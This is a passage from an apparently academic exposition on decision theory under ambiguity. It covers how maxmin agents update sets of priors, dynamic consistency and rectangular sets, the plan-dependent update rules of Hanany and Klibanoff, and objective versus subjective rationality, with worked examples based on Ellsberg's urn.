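In the example of the fair coin and Ellsberg's urn, the agent learns only whether the coin and the ball match. Heads with a match has probability at most 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and tails with a match has probability at most 1/2. After a match, the agent gives heads a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. After no match, it gives heads 3/5. Its best bet is worth 3/5 in either case, so it welcomes the information, unlike an agent that updates every prior. If the agent knows nothing about a signal's reliability, each state might produce the signal with probability 1, so the agent keeps its original probabilities.

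Tang characterises the rule with three axioms. Under the first, the conditional preference may depend only on the priors' probabilities for the signal received. Under the second, the relative odds of two states may depend only on the priors' probabilities involving those states. Prior-by-prior updating satisfies both but violates the third, which concerns an act that is worth the same before and after a signal. Improving the act's payoff in one state when that signal occurs must raise its value after the signal at least as much as its value before. The idea is that the signal makes the improvement more likely to matter.

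The formula can take its figures from different priors, so it may give a distribution that no prior in P would have produced. An advantage of the rule is that independent signals lead to the same belief in any order. But every possible signal can lower the value of the same bet. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a signal takes one of two values. In the first state each value has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and in the second between 0.2 and 0.8. Whichever value the agent sees, the odds become 9 to 8 in favour of the first state, and the value of a bet on the second state falls from 1/2 to 8/17. The agent could have predicted this fall before seeing the signal.

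The rule also needs a precise starting point. Without one, Tang's last axiom can require each state's updated probability to be at least the highest that any prior gave it. In one of Tang's examples, two states would need probabilities of at least 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to more than 1. The rule therefore does not apply to Ellsberg's own bets on red and black, where the agent is unsure about the colours themselves.

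## When does a maxmin agent still want to carry out the plan made before the event?

A maxmin agent that follows any of the updating rules so far may abandon a plan it preferred beforehand. Requiring dynamic consistency after every event would restrict it to a single prior, but in most decision problems the agent could learn only a few events. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, require consistency only after those events. Economists had not agreed on a rule for updating sets of priors, so they assumed consistency to see which rule it would imply.

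Their answer is simplest for a single announcement. A fixed partition divides the states into events called cells, exactly one of which occurs. The agent will learn which cell contains the true state, and has maxmin preferences both before and after learning this. These preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular for that partition and the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

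### Rectangular sets

Every prior consists of probabilities for the cells and conditional probabilities inside each cell. A set P is rectangular for the cells E1, ..., En if it contains every distribution of the form

m(E1) × [p1 given E1] + ... + m(En) × [pn given En],

where m, p1, ..., pn are any members of P. If all of these are the same prior, the formula returns that prior, so the condition matters only when they differ. Suppose one prior in P makes a recession unlikely, and another takes a bleak view of what a recession would do to share prices. P must then also contain a prior with the first one's probability of a recession and the second one's view of share prices.

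With a rectangular set, the value of an act breaks into two steps:

V(f) = min over m in P of [m(E1) × V(f given E1) + ... + m(En) × V(f given En)],

V(f given Ei) = min over p in P of EU(f, p given Ei).

On the right-hand side, the agent finds the worst case inside each cell and then the worst probabilities for the cells. V(f) instead evaluates the whole plan with a single prior from P. If P is not rectangular, it may not contain a prior that combines these worst cases, so V(f) can be higher than the right-hand side but never lower.

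A rectangular set therefore makes the agent consistent. Under any prior, the expected utility of f is the average of its conditional expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Since P contains every combination, picking the worst conditional distribution in one cell does not limit the choice in another, and the minimum splits as shown. If we replace f in one cell with something the agent would like less after learning that cell, that cell's conditional value falls and the others stay the same. As long as every prior gives the cell positive probability, V(f) falls too, so the ranking before the announcement matches the ranking after it.

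The converse takes more work. Suppose the agent is consistent, and let Di be the set of distributions it uses after learning Ei, whatever that set is. For each cell, find a constant act xi that the agent would consider as good as f after learning Ei. By consistency, putting xi in place of f on that cell does not change the value of the whole act beforehand. After this substitution in every cell, the act pays the same in all states of a cell, so its value depends only on the probabilities of the cells:

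V(f) = min over m in P of [m(E1) × u(x1) + ... + m(En) × u(xn)].

Each u(xi) is the lowest expected utility of f over Di, so the right-hand side is also a maxmin formula. Its set of priors contains every combination of cell probabilities from P with members of D1, ..., Dn. This set is closed, and it is convex because averaging two of its members produces, inside each cell, a weighted average of two members of Di. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a given ranking has only one closed, convex set of priors, so this set must be P. Hence P is rectangular, and Di is the set of distributions that Bayes' rule produces from P.

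The update rule is no surprise, because dynamic consistency implies Pires's axiom for each cell. The restriction on P is what consistency adds.

Epstein and Schneider prove the theorem for an agent that consumes in every period and learns more as time passes. They assume maxmin preferences at each point, consistency from one period to the next, and a ranking of purely risky consumption plans that never changes. They also assume consequentialism, and that the agent starts out considering every event possible. The agent's value today is then the worst case, over its beliefs about the next period alone, of current utility plus the discounted value of continuing. An economist can therefore solve the model backwards from the last period, one step at a time. (The step-by-step formula relies on taking only a minimum, and it generally fails for an alpha-maxmin agent even with a rectangular set.)

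Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, showed that an agent can use the maxmin model at every stage of a decision and still satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Rank-dependent models, which are related to Choquet expected utility, can depart from expected utility at only one stage. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with noticing, in a special setting, that a rectangular set implies consistency.

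Wang derives a similar step-by-step formula for an agent that ranks consumption plans together with the information that will arrive. Under his version of the generalized Bayes rule, updating a prior in today's set must give a member of tomorrow's set, and combining today's cell probabilities with any members of tomorrow's sets must give a member of today's set. The second requirement is rectangularity, which makes his rule stricter than the statisticians' rule of the same name. Epstein and Schneider point out that his axioms cover only the case where the agent's beliefs about the next step form the core of a convex capacity.

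### The cost in Ellsberg's urn

The set P of all possible compositions of the urn is not rectangular for the partition into "not yellow" and "yellow". Let m be the probability of "not yellow" and q be the probability of red given "not yellow". Both range from 1/3 to 1 across P, but more black balls raise m and lower q, and the product mq, the probability of red, is always 1/3. On a graph of q against m, P is a curve joining two opposite corners of a square.

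The smallest rectangular set that contains P is the whole square, so the probability of red now runs from 1/9 to 1. The lower figure multiplies probabilities from two incompatible urns. "Not yellow" has probability 1/3 if the urn has 60 yellow balls, and red has probability 1/3 after that announcement if the urn has no yellow balls. The result corresponds to an urn with 10 red, 20 black and 60 yellow balls, and the upper figure corresponds to an urn with 90 red balls. The agent knows that its urn is neither of these.

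| Bet | Value with P | Value after "not yellow" | Value with the smallest rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger set, the agent still prefers red to black, but it also prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, so it no longer makes one of the two common choices in Ellsberg's experiment. It would also now rather have a known 1/4 chance of the prize than bet on red, although it knows that a third of the balls are red.

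A smaller set would not solve the problem. In any rectangular set with more than one prior, m or q varies freely, so the probability of red varies too. An agent that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and is consistent for this partition must therefore have a single prior.

The result also holds without extreme compositions. In Epstein and Schneider's own version of the example, the 60 balls that are not red are blue or green instead of black or yellow, and the agent considers anything from 15 to 45 blue balls possible. It will learn whether the ball is green. In the smallest rectangular set, the probability of red ranges from 1/5 to 5/9. A bet on red-or-green is worth 1/2 under both the original set and the rectangular one, while a bet on blue-or-green falls from 2/3 to 4/9, which reverses the ranking.

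Every prior in that version also gives every state positive probability, a condition of the theorem that the full set P does not meet. With the full set, the enlarged agent is consistent about "not yellow" but not entirely about "yellow". Beforehand, it is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on black-or-yellow because it values both at 0, but after hearing "yellow" it strictly prefers the second.

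Suppose instead that someone will announce only whether the ball is red. Every composition gives red a probability of 1/3, and the proportion of black among the other balls can be anything from 0 to 1. P already contains every combination of these probabilities, so it is rectangular for this partition, and the agent can make both of Ellsberg's common choices without wanting to change its plan. An agent that adds priors only where consistency requires them will thus prefer black-or-yellow when it expects to hear about red, and red-or-yellow when it expects to hear about yellow, even though the urn and the bets are the same.

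### Are the added priors beliefs?

One objection is that the agent achieves consistency by adding priors it has no reason to hold. Epstein and Schneider partly accept this. They conclude from the urn example that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic when people have firm intuitions about bets that the next announcement will not settle. The bet on black or yellow is one of these, because the announcement "not yellow" leaves its outcome open.

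For other settings they defend the larger set by distinguishing the probability laws that the agent considers possible, such as the compositions of the urn, from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The set of priors also reflects how the agent reasons about the future, so it depends on everything the agent might learn and when. The smallest rectangular set leaves the agent's beliefs about each next step unchanged and adds only what backward reasoning requires. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, derive the same enlargement from axioms for an agent that also has a partial ranking it is sure of.

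The distinction explains how an urn with 90 red balls can appear in the representation without the agent believing in it, but not why a bet on red should lose two thirds of its value because someone will announce whether the ball is yellow. The bet involves no choice after the announcement, so the agent has none to foresee. Siniscalchi's sophisticated agent also reasons backwards, but it would still value this bet at 1/3, because it lowers the value of a plan only if it expects not to carry it out.

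The defence works better when the agent's uncertainty concerns one step at a time. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by one unit each period, where the agent knows only a range for the probability of a rise. Suppose this range is 0.4 to 0.6, and a bet pays if the next two moves are in the same direction. If one unknown probability governs both moves, the bet wins with probability at least 1/2. The rectangular set also contains laws under which the probability changes after the first move, so that a repeat always has probability 0.4, and the bet is worth only 0.4. That value is reasonable for someone who suspects that conditions shift from period to period, but too low for someone watching repeated tosses of one coin with a fixed, unknown bias.

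Some sets fall between these cases, such as the set of all models within a given statistical distance of a reference model. Economists use this kind of set to study decisions that should hold up even if the reference model is wrong. Such a set is not rectangular. Epstein and Schneider know of no intuitive choice that enlarging it would rule out, but they admit they cannot prove there is none.

Their theorem also qualifies the complaint that prior-by-prior updating never learns from unlikely events. Rectangularity does not restrict the agent's beliefs about the next step after any history. A modeller can decide, for example, that the range for the next draw from Ellsberg's urn should narrow after a long run of black balls, perhaps by using Kovach's threshold. Working backwards from the last draw then gives exactly one rectangular set with those beliefs about each step, and updating every prior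 in it reproduces the narrowing. The agent learns, but only because the modeller has built a learning rule into the set of priors, and the theorem does not determine which rule to use.

### When separate choices preserve the original priors

Statisticians who work with sets of priors face the same conflict. They can choose in advance the plan with the best worst case, or wait for the data and choose the action with the best worst case over the updated priors. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks what an agent that waits must implicitly believe before seeing the data.

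Lim considers joint beliefs about the state and the observation, and assumes that all the agent's priors agree on the probability of each observation, so the agent learns nothing about which prior to trust. An agent that plans in advance combines one prior at a time with the statistical model that links states to observations. An agent that waits acts as if it had planned with a larger set of joint beliefs, in which a different prior can be updated after each observation. This is the smallest rectangular set containing the original joint beliefs. Lim then checks whether the larger set still implies the same priors about the state alone.

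In his example, an official decides whether to approve a policy whose effect on one population is uncertain. A study measures the policy's effect on a second population, which is either −2 or 2 with equal probability. The effects on the two populations differ by at most 1, so the effect on the first lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The official believes that this effect averages zero. Under each of the official's priors, it therefore averages −t in the lower range and t in the upper range, for some t from 1 to 3. The study reports the correct sign with probability p ≥ 1/2.

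Approving the policy whatever the study reports has an expected loss of zero under every prior. The agent can also evaluate the same decision separately after each report.

- After a negative report, the expected effect is −(2p − 1) × t. The worst case is t = 3, with a loss of 3 × (2p − 1).
- After a positive report, the expected effect is (2p − 1) × t. The worst case is t = 1, with a gain of 2p − 1.

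The two reports are equally probable, so the average loss is 2p − 1. The policy therefore looks worse the more accurate the study is, even though approval does not depend on the report. The calculation uses t = 3 after one report and t = 1 after the other. Together, these values imply an average effect of −(2p − 1), which the official had ruled out. If the official must make the same choice after either report and breaks ties in favour of approval, then whenever p is above 1/2, planning in advance leads to approval and separate evaluation after each report leads to rejection. An official who could respond to the report would approve after a positive one and reject after a negative one under either method, so the example shows that separate evaluation distorts the policy's value, not that it makes the official abandon a plan.

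Lim's main theorem gives the condition under which this distortion cannot happen. Put two states in the same group if they give every observation the same probability, so that no data could tell them apart. When the possible states form a closed and bounded set, the enlarged joint beliefs preserve the original priors if and only if those priors meet two requirements. They must all assign the same probabilities to the groups, and they must include every combination of distributions within the groups, where each group's distribution comes from a given set. Data then change only the probabilities of the groups, and averaging over the possible observations restores them. The official's priors fail the second requirement because the zero average links the two groups, so that a prior with a mean of −3 in the lower range must have a mean of 3 in the upper one.

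Ellsberg's urn passes the test if the announcement is whether the ball is red. Lim's theorem does not cover the announcement about yellow, which has different probabilities under different priors. The earlier example with a fair coin and the urn fails the test. The agent values a bet on heads at 0 after hearing that the coin and the ball match, and at 1/3 after hearing that they do not. Each announcement has probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 1/6 under the enlarged set.

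Lim also shows that the enlarged set preserves the original priors exactly when it preserves the agent's ranking of every collection of acts whose payoffs do not depend on the data. He argues that statisticians should use separate worst-case choice only when this condition holds. A further theorem supports him by showing that, under the same condition, a more informative experiment is never worth less to an agent that chooses after seeing the data. Lim accepts an enlargement as genuine caution when it lets the worst-case distribution within a group vary with the observation, because no data could rule out such variation. He objects only when the enlargement adds priors about the state that the agent had excluded.

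### A criterion built from the later choices

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, begin with cases in which the plan made in advance seems mistaken. They mainly criticize minimax regret, the rule of choosing the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan for the true state is smallest. In an example they take from Jörg Stoye, 1,000 patients receive an old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 receive a new one and 99 recover. Under the minimax-regret plan, each recovery on the new treatment and each failure on the old one counts as a point for the new treatment. The total is 549 points out of 1,100, just under half, so the plan prescribes the old treatment. Few doctors would follow it after seeing the data. Such unequal groups would be very unlikely if a coin toss had assigned the treatments, as the plan assumes, but Lim and Park also find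 milder conflicts between minimax regret and standard statistical tests in data from a real experiment.

They propose that the agent begin with the criterion it will use after seeing the data, and evaluate plans accordingly. Let μ(z) be the probability of observation z, and let Q(z) be the set of distributions over states that the agent will use after z. The value of a plan f is

V(f) = sum over z of μ(z) × [min over q in Q(z) of EU(f after z, q)].

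Three axioms characterise this criterion when there are finitely many states and observations. They apply to a ranking of acts whose payoffs can depend on both the state and the observation.

- Among acts whose payoffs depend only on the observation, the agent maximises expected utility under one distribution that gives every observation positive probability.
- If two acts differ only after one observation, their ranking does not depend on what they both pay after the others. This is the sure-thing principle, limited to observations.
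- The ranking that the second axiom defines after each observation is a maxmin preference.

Lim and Park prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it has the stated form, and that μ and the sets Q(z) are then unique. Their proof uses the same kind of substitution as the converse of Epstein and Schneider's theorem. It replaces the act, after each observation, with an equally good constant act. The resulting act depends only on the observation, so the first axiom determines its value. A companion theorem covers minimax regret.

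The sets Q(z) need not come from updating priors about the state. The agent could use a statistical confidence region, for instance. Lim's criterion is the special case in which Q(z) contains the updated priors. In terms of joint beliefs about states and observations, however, the formula is an ordinary maxmin rule with a rectangular set, and updating that set prior by prior produces Q(z). The agent's earlier and later rankings are therefore linked in the way Epstein and Schneider found.

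The first axiom is restrictive because it excludes ambiguity about the observation itself. To apply the criterion to an announcement about yellow in Ellsberg's urn, the agent would need an exact probability for yellow. If the agent chose 1/3, and still allowed red any probability from 1/3 to 1 after "not yellow", a bet on red-or-yellow would be worth 5/9 and a bet on black-or-yellow 1/3. The agent would carry out its plans, but it would still not make the second of Ellsberg's common choices, which is to bet on black-or-yellow.

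## What if the updated preference may depend on the plan already chosen?

An agent with a non-rectangular set of priors can make both of the choices common among Ellsberg's subjects and still carry out its plans, if it may have different preferences after the same event depending on the plan it chose. Hanany and Klibanoff developed update rules of this kind for maxmin preferences in 2007. These were the first rules to let an agent make Ellsberg's choices and remain consistent after every event to which all its priors give positive probability.

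In their theory, an update rule takes four inputs: the ex ante preference, the event E, the menu of acts available to the agent, and the plan g that the agent chose. It outputs a preference after E. The menu contains all mixtures of its acts, because the agent can choose at random.

### Keeping the plan optimal

Their consistency axiom requires that, after E, the plan g is at least as good as every act on the menu that pays the same as g outside E. The axiom leaves out acts that pay differently outside E because wishing for one of them after E does not make the original choice a mistake. For example, someone who has spread a fixed budget over bets on several colours will wish, on learning the colour, that they had bet it all on that one.

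The axiom requires only that the agent's best choice remain best after E. It is therefore weaker than the dynamic consistency used in the impossibility result, which requires the conditional preference to preserve every comparison. Four further axioms describe the preference after E.

- It satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, so it has a maxmin representation.
- The agent is indifferent between acts that differ only outside E.
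- The agent ranks constant acts as it did before.
- If the agent was indifferent between fEx and a constant act x, it finds f at least as good as x after E (the half of Pires's axiom that Kovach also keeps).

Under each conditional preference, the ranking of two acts therefore still does not depend on their payoffs outside E. Those payoffs matter indirectly, because they help determine which plan was best, and that plan helps determine which conditional preference the agent has.

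### Which priors can the agent keep?

Here, a prior in P supports the plan if, under that prior, no act on the menu that agrees with g outside E has a higher expected utility than g. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a rule satisfies their axioms exactly when it produces a closed, convex set of updated priors of the following form. The set contains the Bayesian update of some supporting prior r. It may also contain the updates of other priors in P, as long as each gives g at least as high an expected utility after E as r does.

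Such a set keeps g optimal because r is then the worst case for g. No relevant alternative does better than g under r, so none can have a higher worst case. Conversely, if none of g's worst-case priors after E supported it, some act on the menu would do better than g under all of them, and mixing a little of that act into g would raise the lowest expected utility. The same argument, applied before the event, shows that a supporting prior always exists.

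In Ellsberg's urn, let E be "not yellow". A composition supports a bet on red if the urn holds at most 30 black balls, and a bet on black if it holds at least 30. In each case, many updated sets are consistent with the chosen bet. Hanany and Klibanoff single out the largest, which keeps every prior that values the plan after E at least as highly as some supporting prior does. A larger set means more ambiguity, so this rule preserves as much ambiguity as consistency allows and drops only the priors that the agent must give up.

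| | Yellow pays nothing | Yellow pays the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Red | Black or yellow |
| Black balls in the compositions kept | 0 to 30 | 30 to 60 |
| Updated probability of red | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Value of red after "not yellow" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of black after "not yellow" | 0 | 1/2 |

The agent bets on red in one case and on black in the other, as it planned. Prior-by-prior updating would have kept the whole range from 1/3 to 1 in both cases. If P is rectangular for E and its complement, the agent can follow its plan without dropping any priors, and the largest set contains the update of every prior. The rule then agrees with Epstein and Schneider's.

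### Why the menu has to matter

The two sets in the table share one member, the distribution that makes red and black equally probable. An agent that always adopted this distribution after "not yellow" would be willing to follow either plan, so one updated set might seem to be enough.

Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option. In this urn, suppose the option gives a 0.6 chance of the prize if the ball is red or black, and pays the same as the two bets if it is yellow. Beforehand, the option is worth 0.2 if yellow pays nothing and 0.6 if yellow pays the prize, so the original plans, worth 1/3 and 2/3, are still best. But with this option available, the agent will keep its bet on red only if it gives red a probability of at least 0.6, and its bet on black only if it gives red at most 0.4. It must act as if the urn held at most 20 black balls in the first case and at least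 45 in the second.

Even the event and the plan together do not determine the updated set. Suppose a plan gives a 0.7 chance of the prize on red and a 0.4 chance on black and on yellow. This plan is the 50-50 mixture of the two acts on each of these menus, and all of these acts give a 0.4 chance on yellow.

| Act | Chance on red | Chance on black | Value before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
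| Menu 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Menu 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Menu 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Menu 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The plan is the best choice from either menu. After "not yellow", the agent judges all these acts by its lowest probability of red, β, because none of them gives a higher chance on black than on red. The plan is then worth 0.4 + 0.3β. For the plan to be at least as good as the act that gives a 0.85 chance on red, in menu 1, β must be at most 1/2. For it to be at least as good as a sure 0.6 chance, in menu 2, β must be at least 2/3, so no single updated set satisfies both conditions.

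The conflict comes from a kink in the ex ante preference. The plan pays the same on black and yellow, which is the point where the worst composition of the urn switches. If the agent were offered slightly more on black, it would worry that the urn held no black balls and would value the gain at nothing. If it had to give up a little on black, it would worry that the urn held 60 black balls and would want twice that amount added on red. The plan is therefore best at many rates of exchange between red and black. After the event, the agent has only one rate for acts of this kind, and the rate needed to keep the plan best depends on the menu.

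The example also shows why the consistency axiom cannot be much stronger. Menu 1 forces β to be 1/2, and the agent is then indifferent between the plan and acts it had ranked strictly lower. So no rule can always preserve strict preferences for the plan. Nor can the axiom cover acts that were never on the menu, because the constraints from both menus would then apply at once. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that no rule can always preserve the ranking of the options the agent did not choose.

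Once the menu is given, the updated preference need not depend on which plan was chosen. When several plans tie for best, a rule can ignore which of them the agent picked, but this may remove ambiguity that the updated preference could otherwise keep. In one example with three states, the largest consistent set gives state 1 an updated probability between 0.125 and 0.6 after one choice, and between 0.6 and 7/9 after another. A rule that treats both choices alike must give state 1 a probability of exactly 0.6, which removes all the ambiguity.

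### Beyond maxmin

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the theory to nearly all continuous and monotonic preferences that satisfy uncertainty aversion. The general condition is that some distribution on E satisfies two requirements. The plan must have the highest expected utility under it among the relevant acts on the menu, and every act that the agent strictly prefers to the plan after E must have a higher expected utility under it than the plan. For a maxmin agent, the worst-case priors for the plan satisfy the second requirement. The result also covers models of regret, in which the ranking depends on the menu from the start.

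For the smooth model, the theory yields an explicit formula. Write the value of an act as a weighted average of φ(EU(f, p)) over the priors, with φ increasing and concave. After E, Hanany and Klibanoff multiply the weight that Bayes' rule would give p by

φ′(EU(g, p)) / φ′(EU(g, p given E)).

Since φ′ falls as utility rises, the formula favours priors under which E is good news for the plan.

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that Ellsberg's urn holds 20 or 40 black balls, and φ(x) = −e^(−x). After "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives the urn with 20 black balls a weight of 0.417, and the agent would then bet on red in both versions of the problem, by a tiny margin. The new rule gives this urn a weight of 0.459 if the agent had planned to bet on red, and 0.376 if it had planned to bet on black-or-yellow. With these weights, the agent follows its plan in both cases.

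This is the only consistent rule that reweights Bayes' rule by factors that do not depend on the agent's initial weights. Its result does not depend on the order in which information arrives. Once the plan is fixed, the result does not depend on the menu either, because a smooth preference has no kinks.

Some ambiguity-averse agents do not need to remember the plan to update their preferences. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences are variational preferences in which the penalty on a distribution grows with its relative entropy with respect to a reference distribution. An agent with these preferences can update by applying Bayes' rule to the reference distribution and changing nothing else.

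### Should a payoff that can no longer happen still matter?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and the agent's own plan is no evidence of how many black balls there are. Siniscalchi, who has his own doubts about the approach, replies that Hanany and Klibanoff propose precisely that later preferences depend on earlier plans, so calling this a distortion of beliefs only expresses a dislike of it.

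Machina (1989) gives a more substantial defence in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, which concerns lotteries with known odds. An agent that violates expected utility has non-separable preferences, meaning that how much it values a payoff in one event depends on what it would have received in others. Telling this agent to ignore forgone payoffs once the event has occurred amounts to asking it to treat the events as separable. Machina argues that the agent has consumed the risk it has already borne, but that this risk can still be relevant to its remaining choices.

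Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The child who loses the toss points out that the mother still prefers tossing to handing over the treat, and asks for a second toss. She answers that the child has already had a chance, and few people would call her irrational.

The analogy with the urn is imperfect. The mother cares about the fairness of the toss, and the toss has taken place. With the urn, when yellow pays the prize, the agent plans to bet on black because the payoff on yellow insures against an urn with few black balls. Once the agent learns "not yellow", that insurance has ended without paying anything, and it is less clear what the agent has consumed.

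Whether this matters depends on what the agent ultimately wants. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers the objection that agents with non-separable preferences do badly by their own standards. If an agent's attitude to uncertain prospects is part of what it ultimately wants, and not just a means to good outcomes, its choices over time do not show that it is irrational. An agent that values having held a well-insured position could accept Machina's argument, but one that cares only about the prize needs another reason to stick to its plan.

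Hanany and Klibanoff offer such a reason. An agent that could choose its update rule in advance would always choose a consistent one, because it would then carry out the plan it likes best. An inconsistent agent that fails to foresee its own reversal can do worse in every state. Suppose yellow pays the prize, and someone offers the agent a small sum to commit to red. An agent that updates prior by prior may refuse because it expects to bet on black, then bet on red anyway and miss the payment. This is a good reason to follow the plan, but it does not show that the agent should change its opinion of the urn.

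Machina's argument also suggests a simpler rule, which Machina and David Schmeidler stated for acts in 1992. It ranks f above h after E exactly when fEg ranks above hEg ex ante, where g is the plan. In the urn this amounts to the optimistic rule when yellow pays nothing and the pessimistic rule when yellow pays the prize, so the agent again follows both plans. But it is a fixed-act rule, and with an intermediate payoff on yellow the updated preference would no longer be maxmin. Hanany and Klibanoff keep the maxmin form by requiring only that the plan remain optimal after E. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) shows that a differentiable preference satisfying even Machina's version of consistency comes arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low probability. This result does not apply to maxmin preferences because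 their kinks make them non-differentiable.

The dispute matters in practice when the agent gets an offer it had not planned for. On the original menu, every consistent rule permits the planned choice, so the updated set does no more than support the plan. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent can choose between a bet on red and a known 0.4 chance of the prize. Under the rule that keeps the most ambiguity, an agent that had planned to bet on red takes the bet, and one that had planned to bet on black-or-yellow takes the known chance. Neither plan covered this offer, so sticking to a plan cannot justify the difference. But to learn the whole conditional preference, an observer has to make such offers, and must also know the original menu and plan to interpret the answers.

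## What changes when the agent also has a partial ranking it is sure of?

Every update rule so far treats all of the agent's preferences alike, but the agent has better reasons for some of them than for others. With Ellsberg's urn, the agent can show anyone that a bet on black-or-yellow is better than a bet on red, because 60 balls win the first bet and 30 win the second. It has no such argument for preferring red to black, since the urn might hold 60 black balls.

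In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) describe the agent by two rankings. The objective preference contains the comparisons that the agent could convince others are right, and it may leave some pairs of acts unranked. The subjective preference is complete. It records what the agent chooses when it has to choose, and others cannot convince the agent that these choices are wrong. Gilboa and colleagues say that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", which here does not mean true. They compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics.

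### How caution produces maxmin

The objective preference is transitive, monotonic and continuous, and it satisfies the full independence axiom, for mixtures with any act. Gilboa and colleagues argue that anyone who can prove f at least as good as g can add the standard case for independence to that proof, and so prove the same about the mixtures. The agent must be able to compare all constant acts, so any gaps in the ranking come from uncertainty about the states and not from unsettled tastes. These axioms hold if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of priors such that

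f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when EU(f, p) ≥ EU(g, p) for every p in P.

Economists call this a Bewley representation, after Truman Bewley, who proposed the model in the 1980s. Two more axioms connect the objective preference to the subjective one.

- Consistency. If f is objectively at least as good as g, the agent weakly prefers f to g when it has to choose.
- Caution. Unless f is objectively at least as good as a constant act x, the agent weakly prefers x to f when it has to choose.

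If the subjective preference also satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, it must be maxmin, with the same utility function and the same set P. To see why, let m be the lowest expected utility of f over P, and compare f with a constant act x.

- If u(x) is at most m, every prior ranks f at least as high as x. The agent is sure of this comparison, so by consistency it weakly prefers f.
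- If u(x) is above m, at least one prior ranks f below x. The agent is not sure that f is at least as good, so by caution it weakly prefers x.

By continuity, the agent is indifferent between f and a constant act with utility m. The same holds for every act, so the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. Uncertainty aversion follows from caution here, so it needn't be a separate axiom.

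An agent that is indifferent among all acts would also satisfy both linking axioms, so the theorem needs some conditions on the subjective preference itself. Gilboa and colleagues drop most of these conditions by strengthening caution to "default to certainty", under which the agent strictly prefers x whenever it is not sure that f is at least as good. The subjective preference then only has to be complete, transitive and continuous.

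The agent is never sure that a bet on black is at least as good as a known chance of the prize, however small, because the urn may contain no black balls. Because it is cautious, it always takes the known chance, so the bet is worth 0. It is sure that a bet on red is as good as a known 1/3 chance, so that bet is worth 1/3.

Gilboa and colleagues describe caution as much more demanding than consistency. An agent that satisfies only consistency may complete its ranking with any part of P. For example, it could act as if the urn held 30 black balls and maximise expected utility from then on. Frick and colleagues replace caution with security-potential dominance, which depends on an act's best case as well as its worst.

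### What is beyond dispute after "not yellow"?

Full dynamic consistency and consequentialism together force a maxmin agent to have a single prior, but they put no such restriction on an objective preference, which need not be complete. Payoffs outside E cancel under each prior, so the ranking of fEg and g under a prior that gives E positive probability is the same as the ranking of f and g under its Bayesian update. If every prior in P gives E positive probability, updating prior by prior therefore makes the objective preference dynamically consistent. Conversely, dynamic consistency requires the objective preference after E to be unanimity among the updated priors.

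Bewley had already discussed this equivalence as a kind of folk theorem, as had Epstein and Le Breton. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proved it for agents with an invariant biseparable preference in *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences* (2008). In their paper, an observer can derive the objective preference from the agent's choices by keeping only the comparisons that no mixing can reverse.

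For Ellsberg's urn, the agent is sure of the following.

| Comparison | Before the announcement | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red against black | Unranked | Unranked |
| Red-or-yellow against black-or-yellow | Unranked | Unranked |
| Red against black-or-yellow | Black-or-yellow is better | Unranked |
| Red against a known 1/2 chance | The known chance is better | Unranked |
| Red against a known 1/3 chance | Equally good | Red is better |

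Red and black pay the same on yellow, so dynamic consistency requires the comparison between them to stay the same after the announcement. The same holds for red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. In the other three rows, the two options pay differently on yellow, and the announcement can make the agent sure of a comparison it was unsure of, or unsure of one it was sure of.

The maxmin agent's reversal after "not yellow" involves only unranked pairs, so at no point could it have proved either choice right.

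Dynamic consistency also prevents the agent from discarding any prior. If the agent kept only the most likely composition after "not yellow", it would become sure that black is better than red, a comparison it was unsure of before. Keeping every prior protects the agent from such unfounded certainty after one announcement, but it fits badly with the analogy to significance levels. An agent may reject an urn with a single black ball if it sees a hundred black draws before it settles on P, but not if it sees them afterwards.

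The result of Ghirardato and colleagues alone does not determine how the agent chooses between options that the partial ranking leaves unranked. For example, an agent could switch from maxmin before the announcement to maxmax after it, and the comparisons that no mixing can reverse would still follow the updated priors.

### Forced choices after an event

Faro and Lefort (2019) close this gap in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* by linking the objective preference before the event directly to the subjective preference after it.

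- Intertemporal consistency. If fEg is objectively at least as good as g beforehand, the agent weakly prefers f to g after E.
- Intertemporal default to certainty. Unless fEx is objectively at least as good as the constant act x beforehand, the agent strictly prefers x to f after E.

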